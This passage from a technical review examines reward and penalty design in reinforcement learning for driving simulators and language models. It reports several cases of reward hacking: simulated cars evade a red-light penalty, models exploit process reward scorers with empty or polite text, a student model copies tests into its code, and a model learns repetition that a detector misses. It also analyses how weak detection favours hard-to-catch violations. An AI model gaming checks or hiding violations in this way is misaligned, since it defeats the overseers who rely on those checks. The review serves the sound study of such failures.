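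Objectives can be ranked instead of added together. In a *lexicographic* method, the car first narrows its choice to actions that meet a safety threshold and only then considers comfort. Because comfort cannot make up for missing the safety threshold, the designer doesn't need to find the right size for a crash penalty. The designer must still choose the thresholds, and the method cannot treat two objectives as equally important.

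*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. Collision penalties, speed terms and penalties for straying from the lane centre were among the most common reward terms. How often these terms appear doesn't show whether the penalties are large enough, but several recent papers report the values they used.

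*SceneFactory* (2026) uses a reward that sums ten terms. A collision subtracts 6, each metre of progress along the route adds 2, and each step spent driving slower than 1 metre per second subtracts 0.05. Three metres of progress therefore offset a crash. If an obstacle permanently blocks the road, waiting for more than 120 steps brings a larger total penalty than crashing, ignoring discounting. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a car may drive into an obstacle for this reason.

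*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of −10 for hitting another vehicle, −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, −15 for leaving the road, and +25 for arriving. The car is therefore penalized less for hitting another vehicle than for swerving off the road to avoid it. If only these final rewards count and a parked car gets 0, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked when more than 37.5% of trips succeed, even if every failed trip hits a pedestrian. These figures describe only the reward, and an additional safety mechanism could still keep the trained car from behaving this way.

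Other recent designs balance the reward terms more carefully. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward with one that adds terms for speed, lane position and comfort. The collision coefficient is 0.5 in the simple reward and 3.0 in the other. One would expect an increase if the added terms require a larger penalty.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) combines the terms differently. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole stretch scores −5, regardless of earlier progress. Otherwise, factors for speed, comfort and distance from danger multiply the progress reward rather than adding to it. A stationary car in no danger earns no progress reward and so scores 0, which is higher than the score for any crash within the same stretch. How much risk is worth taking still depends on the expected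 progress if the car doesn't crash.

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes another common approach, using a benchmark's driving score directly as the reward. This follows the audit's advice that the true reward should match the main performance measure, but any weakness in the benchmark becomes a weakness in the reward. The survey notes that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change looks natural or a car yields at the right moment.

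*CARE-Drive* (2026) tested whether adding a progress reward, gated by safety conditions, improves on such a score. The shaping made almost no difference in this test. The test score rose from 88.738 to 88.840 with a weight of 1 and fell slightly below the original with a weight of 2.

### Safe driving with shaped rewards

The audit tested reward functions, not the cars trained with them, so a flawed reward does not prove that the trained policy was unsafe. All nine rewards score a completed trip higher than a crash halfway. They therefore give a car that can finish safely no incentive to crash, even where the explicit penalty is negligible. The flaw matters when a safe trip is impossible, when the agent drives too poorly to complete one, or when a faster and riskier style earns more reward.

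Much of the deterrent against crashing comes from the future reward the car would lose. At the midpoint of the roundabout route, a crash loses the car about 612 in future rewards, in addition to the penalty. One second before the end, it loses only 49, so the deterrent is much weaker near the destination.

This may explain a result in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026). Its shaped reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the agent reportedly learned to drive safely even with a crash penalty of 0, as long as it received no reward after a collision. The paper attributes this to the shaped reward teaching the agent to anticipate risks. Losing all later rewards would also discourage crashing, much like losing a survival bonus.

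The strongest counter-evidence comes from Gigaflow, a system in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. Its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). Gigaflow's reward includes shaped terms of the kind the audit criticises, such as rewards for staying near the lane centre.

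Sisask and his co-authors trained their own cars with a similar reward on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C varies at random between 0 and 1 from car to car, so that the traffic includes both careful and reckless drivers. For testing, they set C to 1, so a crash at 10 metres per second carries a penalty of 2. A car receives only 0.25 for each waypoint, about every five seconds, and the shaped terms add very little. The penalty therefore cancels the reward from more than half a minute of good driving, compared with a fifth of a second for the explicit penalty in the roundabout task.

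This reward would still fail the audit's third check, because its indifference point at that speed is about 0.4 km per collision, far below any human standard. Yet on three CARLA benchmarks, the better of the two trained models was involved in only 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, a record that Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's. The indifference point marks the worst driving that still earns more than staying parked. An agent earns more by driving more safely than that, and it may learn to do so with enough training.

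The trained cars did exploit a loophole in the penalty for running red lights. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalised crossing it, so some cars drove around the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% of them to this trick. In most of the rest, the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which the benchmark counts as a violation but the training reward did not penalise. Gigaflow's cars ran very few red lights, although its traffic-light reward was very similar, as far as Sisask and colleagues know.

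## Dense rewards and violation penalties in language-model training

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often have to decide what counts as failure and then find a way to detect it. In a driving simulator, by contrast, it is clear what counts as a crash, and the simulator can register every one.

The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The sparse reward is typically 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Common surrogate rewards are a score for each step of reasoning, a term for response length, and a learned score that predicts which responses people will prefer. Failure can mean a false answer, an action the developer has forbidden, or a passing mark the model got by exploiting the test.

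Like other sparse rewards, a reward for the final answer gives little information about which actions deserve credit. Step rewards help, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that their labels are expensive and that the model may learn to write plausible steps instead of valid ones.

### Where the control theory applies

Some of the theory carries over to language models. Adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, and responses have a maximum length, which limits the time to failure. If the rewards are also bounded, a program can tell from the text alone whether a response has failed, and every prompt has at least one acceptable response, then a finite penalty is enough to make every optimal policy safe.

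Many developers don't discount rewards when they train language models, so a late penalty keeps its full weight. If they do discount, a penalty at the end of a longer response loses more of its weight. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a penalty keeps about 60% of its weight at the end of a 512-token response, but less than 0.005% at the end of a 10,000-token response.

In language-model training, an unviable state is usually only an analogy. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake in its third step can correct it in the eighth, so the mistake does not make failure unavoidable. If the failure is harm caused by someone acting on the response, it may happen weeks after the training episode ends, and nobody can put a limit on T_f. An agent that searches the web or runs programs also faces uncertain outcomes. In many cases, the failure set is whatever a second model classifies as a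 failure.

### The price of a wrong answer

The simplest penalty calculation needs none of this machinery. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a model that gets 1 for a right answer, −p for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". An untrained agent faced the same choice between attempting a task and standing still, so the same condition applies. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's chance c of being right satisfies

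c > p / (1 + p).

Standing still kept that agent from learning, but a developer may want a language model to say "I don't know." To make the model answer only when its confidence is above t, the developer sets the penalty for a wrong answer to p = t / (1 − t).

| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

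If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always scores at least as well on average as admitting ignorance. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so its expected score is higher than the 0 it would get for abstaining. A penalty of just 0.003 for a wrong answer would make "I don't know" the better response. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests are training them to guess.

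Unlike for the robot on the shelf, there is no penalty here beyond which further increases stop mattering. Raising p from 9 to 99 makes the model withhold every answer it is between 90% and 99% sure of, and most of those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the required confidence in each question's instructions, so one model can adapt to any threshold. They concede that a single penalty treats all errors as equally serious.

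A developer can also reward the model for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" earns a, the model should answer only when c > a, so an abstention reward of 0.75 has the same effect as a penalty of 3. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests abstention rewards on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in the larger models.

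These calculations assume that the grader is always right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match check may reject a correct answer because the list of accepted answers leaves out a valid wording. Suppose the check rejects 10% of correct answers. With a penalty of 9, a model's expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 even when it is certain of its answer, so it has no incentive to answer any question.

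### Step scores that models learned to exploit

A *process reward model* is a second network that scores each step of a response. Reinforcement learning normally adds these scores up, so a response can earn a higher reward by containing more steps that score well. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces training failures to this addition. In one of its examples, a response to a geometry problem began with three steps of planning, which scored well, followed by six steps of calculation, several of which were wrong and scored below zero. Training on the sum made the planning more likely and the wrong calculations less likely, so the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

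The proposed remedy is to value a response by its worst step. In an invented example, three steps score 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4. Their sum is 1.2, and two more planning steps at 0.8 each would raise it to 2.8, but the minimum would stay at −0.4. Steps after the worst one get neither credit nor blame.

Cheng and colleagues trained a step model on human judgements of individual reasoning steps and used it to train three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives results for one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 on five benchmarks before training.

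| Reward | Average score | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores, added up | about 30 at step 80 | collapsed at step 25 |
| Step scores, minimum | 48.3 | exploited from step 270 |
| Checked final answers only | 48.3 | stable |
| Minimum, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | stable |

(They print 49.3 for the second row, but the five scores in their table average 48.3.)

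The scores in the last three rows come from the best version saved during training, so the second row's score doesn't reflect the damage after step 270. Most of the last row's lead comes from a single benchmark, on which it scored 82.5 and the two rows above it scored 60. But the same combination also had the highest average on the other two models, so chance is a less likely explanation. Even with checked answers added, the summed version again collapsed at step 25.

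The minimum delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it. In every run that relied on the step model alone, the model eventually learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The step model processes text from left to right, so it scores a polite opening highly without information about whether anything follows. A response without any reasoning also contains no bad step that could lower the minimum, so the model's behaviour resembles that of an agent that fails early to stop its losses. One step reward given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. It has the same termination bias as the logarithmic reward in imitation learning, so it also favours an empty response unless something else rewards an answer.

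Later work has had mixed results with the same method. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) combines it with a step model trained without human labels. One small model trained this way scored 4 points higher on average than the same model trained on checked answers. But with a supervised step model, two 7-billion-parameter models exploited the reward so quickly that neither had a usable version to evaluate.

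In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems with step scores as its only reward. The reward rose above 0.9, close to its maximum, while the share of correct answers stayed below 4%. The problems are hard for a model of this size, so low accuracy alone proves little, but the reward should not have risen unless accuracy rose too. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the rise in reward to changes in style. How the trained model exploited the reward depended on which model scored the steps. When the reward was one model's score for the last step, the trained model wrote elaborate but flawed arguments. When the reward was the other model's lowest score for any step, it wrote very little and so avoided making errors.

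#### Longer tasks and other dense rewards

Step rewards can still be useful early in training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers, a job that can take more than 60 turns. One model scored each turn, while fixed rules and a different model scored the finished edit. The researchers either kept the weight of the turn scores at 0.5 throughout the 50 training updates or reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

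With the fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising while the agent completed fewer tasks. It reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. On three of the four kinds of task, it did worse than an agent trained only on the finished edit. Reducing the weight to zero kept the early gains and gave the highest overall score, 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training only on the finished edit and 0.284 for the untrained model. Most of the benefit came from the longest kind of task, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. A model judged the quality of those edits, so the gain doesn't measure viewers' opinions.

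Policy invariant explicit shaping also removes the surrogate reward gradually, on a schedule the researchers chose. The developer has to remove the surrogate before the exploit becomes established.

Other developers have changed the reward itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and rewarded for how closely they matched human ones. When the reward counted only how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. Once the reward also accounted for superfluous critiques, the model learned to repeat identical ones, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept hitting the same targets. The researchers then added a check for repetition.

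*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers first suspected that the length limit was cutting responses off. When the collapse recurred after they doubled the limit, they concluded that the structure of the reward was the cause.

### Limiting the preference score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains on the network's score. The score has no upper limit, and very high scores often reflect the network's mistakes more than the quality of the response.

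Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score r with

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of a response from the model as it was before this training. The result lies between 0 and 1 and rises fastest when the two scores are equal. Increasing the margin r − r_ref from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, whereas increasing it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01. They call the method PAR, for "preference as reward".

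The test used a model with 2 billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often the trained model's responses were better than the original's, with a correction for response length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the original | Average length (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% | 3.4 |
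| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling depends on the running average and so rises along with the scores.

With a single reference response, PAR never changes which of two responses gets the higher reward, so an exploit that scored highest before still does. PAR reduces the extra reward for finding the exploit, relative to the penalty that such training usually imposes for drifting away from the original model. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that PAR did little to improve the best version reached during training, but lengthened the period in which the developer could stop and still have a good model. One of the four base models they tried did not collapse even with the unchanged score.

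A bounded score also makes it easier to choose a violation penalty, although Fu and colleagues did not test one. Suppose every response earns between 0 and 1 and every prompt has a permitted response. Ignoring the penalty for drift, subtracting 1 from any response with a detected violation places it below every permitted response. No fixed penalty can guarantee this if the score is unbounded.

### Separate costs and limits on the worst passage

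Developers can also score harm separately from usefulness. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) was an early example. People judged responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and a separate network learned each judgement. Training then maximised the helpfulness score while an adaptive multiplier kept the average harm score below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, many harmless responses can offset one very harmful one.

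The same thing can happen within a single response. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains small "student" models to reason like larger "teacher" models. A student that trains only on correct final answers may reach them through bad reasoning. One student had to calculate the combined length of four 45-inch fish as a percentage of a 300-foot whale's length. It wrongly added the fish's length to the whale's, got 15/315, or 4.76%, and rounded this to the correct answer, 5%.

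A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token that the teacher would have been unlikely to write. Before weighting, the penalty is −ln(probability under the teacher), so a token with a probability of 1/4 has a penalty of about 1.39. Zimmer and colleagues use two short responses to show why no penalty weight always works. The first has token penalties of 1 and 1 and a task reward of 1. The second has token penalties of 2 and 0 and a slightly higher task reward. Their total penalties are equal, so the second scores higher at any weight, although it contains the worst token.

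They instead require the average cost to stay at or below a limit d at every point in the response:

(cost of the first T tokens) / T ≤ d for every T.

With d = 1, the second response breaks the limit at its first token. The next token adds little toward the limit but cannot undo the violation. Any response that breaks the limit stays in violation, so this language model has a precisely defined failure set.

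The limit is less strict late in a response. After 100 tokens with an average cost of 0.2 and d = 1.39, it allows the next token a cost of about 120, which corresponds to a teacher probability near zero. The rule prevents later text from offsetting an error, but predictable text before the error can still offset it.

#### The penalty and the feasibility condition

A response that breaks the limit gets −n and can no longer earn the task reward. Zimmer and colleagues prove that as n goes to infinity, the optimal policy respects the limit with probability 1, provided its value in the limiting problem is finite. This condition holds if some policy respects the limit and has a finite expected reward. If the limit d is so low that no policy can respect it, every policy has a value of negative infinity and the guarantee does not apply.

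To avoid this, they suggest collecting correct answers from a student that has only imitated the teacher, measuring the worst running average in each answer, and setting the limit d near the top of the range of those values. This shows that the limit is achievable on the problems the student solved, but leaves open whether it is achievable on the others.

In Zimmer and colleagues' mathematics tasks, the infinite penalty is unnecessary in theory. The task reward is 0 or 1 and comes only at the end, so a violating response scores below 0 and a permitted one never does. Any positive penalty n is enough if every prompt has a permitted response, as with the sparse reward for reaching a goal inside the viability kernel. However, the student picks its tokens partly at random, so the same method of solving problems may break the limit on some attempts. With the n = 20 they used, a method that always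 succeeds within the limit has an expected score above 0 only if it stays within the limit more than 20/21 of the time, or about 95%.

#### Results in mathematics and code

The table shows results for one student on a set of school mathematics problems. A larger language model judged the reasoning. The last column uses a stricter limit than the one used to train the student in the last row.

| Training | Correct answer | Correct, with sound reasoning | Within the limit |
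|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 76.2% | 64.4% | 1.0% |
| Cost penalty, weight 0.001 | 74.1% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
| Cost penalty, weight 0.1 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 84.3% |
| Limit at every point (d = 1.39) | 76.1% | 65.8% | 83.9% |

The new method kept almost all of the accuracy while staying close to the teacher. Its advantage in sound reasoning was much smaller, about 0.5 to 1.5 points over the next best method in each of three comparisons. One reason may be that the teacher's probabilities are only a rough guide to valid reasoning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.23 across 60,000 responses. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that a valid but unusual step can be penalized heavily.

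In a programming task, the prompt included the tests. The student trained only to pass them learned to copy them into its code. It passed 92.0% of the time, but only 1.8% of its solutions both passed and were soundly reasoned. With the limit, the student passed 45.6% of the time and 34.2% of its solutions were sound. With a well-chosen cost penalty, 34.0% were sound, a difference of one problem in 500.

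### Violations that go undetected

The student that copied the tests received no penalty because the checker recorded only a pass. If a checker catches a violation with probability q and the penalty is p, the expected penalty is q × p, so the penalty needed to deter the violation grows in proportion to 1/q. In the corridor with an exact threshold of 0.73, the penalty would have to exceed 7.3 if the designer detected one failure in ten, and 73 if one in a hundred.

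That calculation assumes that an undetected failure earns nothing extra. An undetected exploit of a test earns the reward for success as well. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability s and otherwise earns 0, while cheating always passes unless the checker catches it. Cheating then has an expected reward of (1 − q) − qp, and honesty is better if

p > (1 − q − s) / q.

With s = 0.3, the penalty must exceed 6 when the checker catches one exploit in ten and 69 when it catches one in a hundred. With s = 0.8, these minimum penalties drop to 1 and 19. Poor detection therefore matters most on tasks the model can't yet do honestly.

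Missed errors also lower, and can eliminate, the confidence threshold below which a model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that benchmarks graded by a language model may accept some wrong answers. With a penalty of 9 and a grader that catches every error, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. If the grader catches 80% of errors and gives full marks for the rest, the threshold falls to 87.5%. If it catches only 10%, the expected reward for a wrong answer is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and the model should answer every question on which it has any chance of being right.

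A larger penalty p can compensate for a low detection probability q only if q stays the same, but q may depend on the model's behaviour. If one form of a violation is detected 50% of the time and another 10%, the expected penalty is 0.4p lower for the second. This difference is 4 when p is 10 and 40 when p is 100, so a larger penalty also strengthens the incentive to switch to forms that are harder to detect, and no penalty deters a form that is never detected.

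Penalising only detected violations can teach a model to conceal them. Cheng and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a run where the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. When they then withheld the reward from responses flagged by a repetition test, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the test did not detect. This doesn't require intent to deceive, since the responses that the test missed kept their reward and training made them more common.
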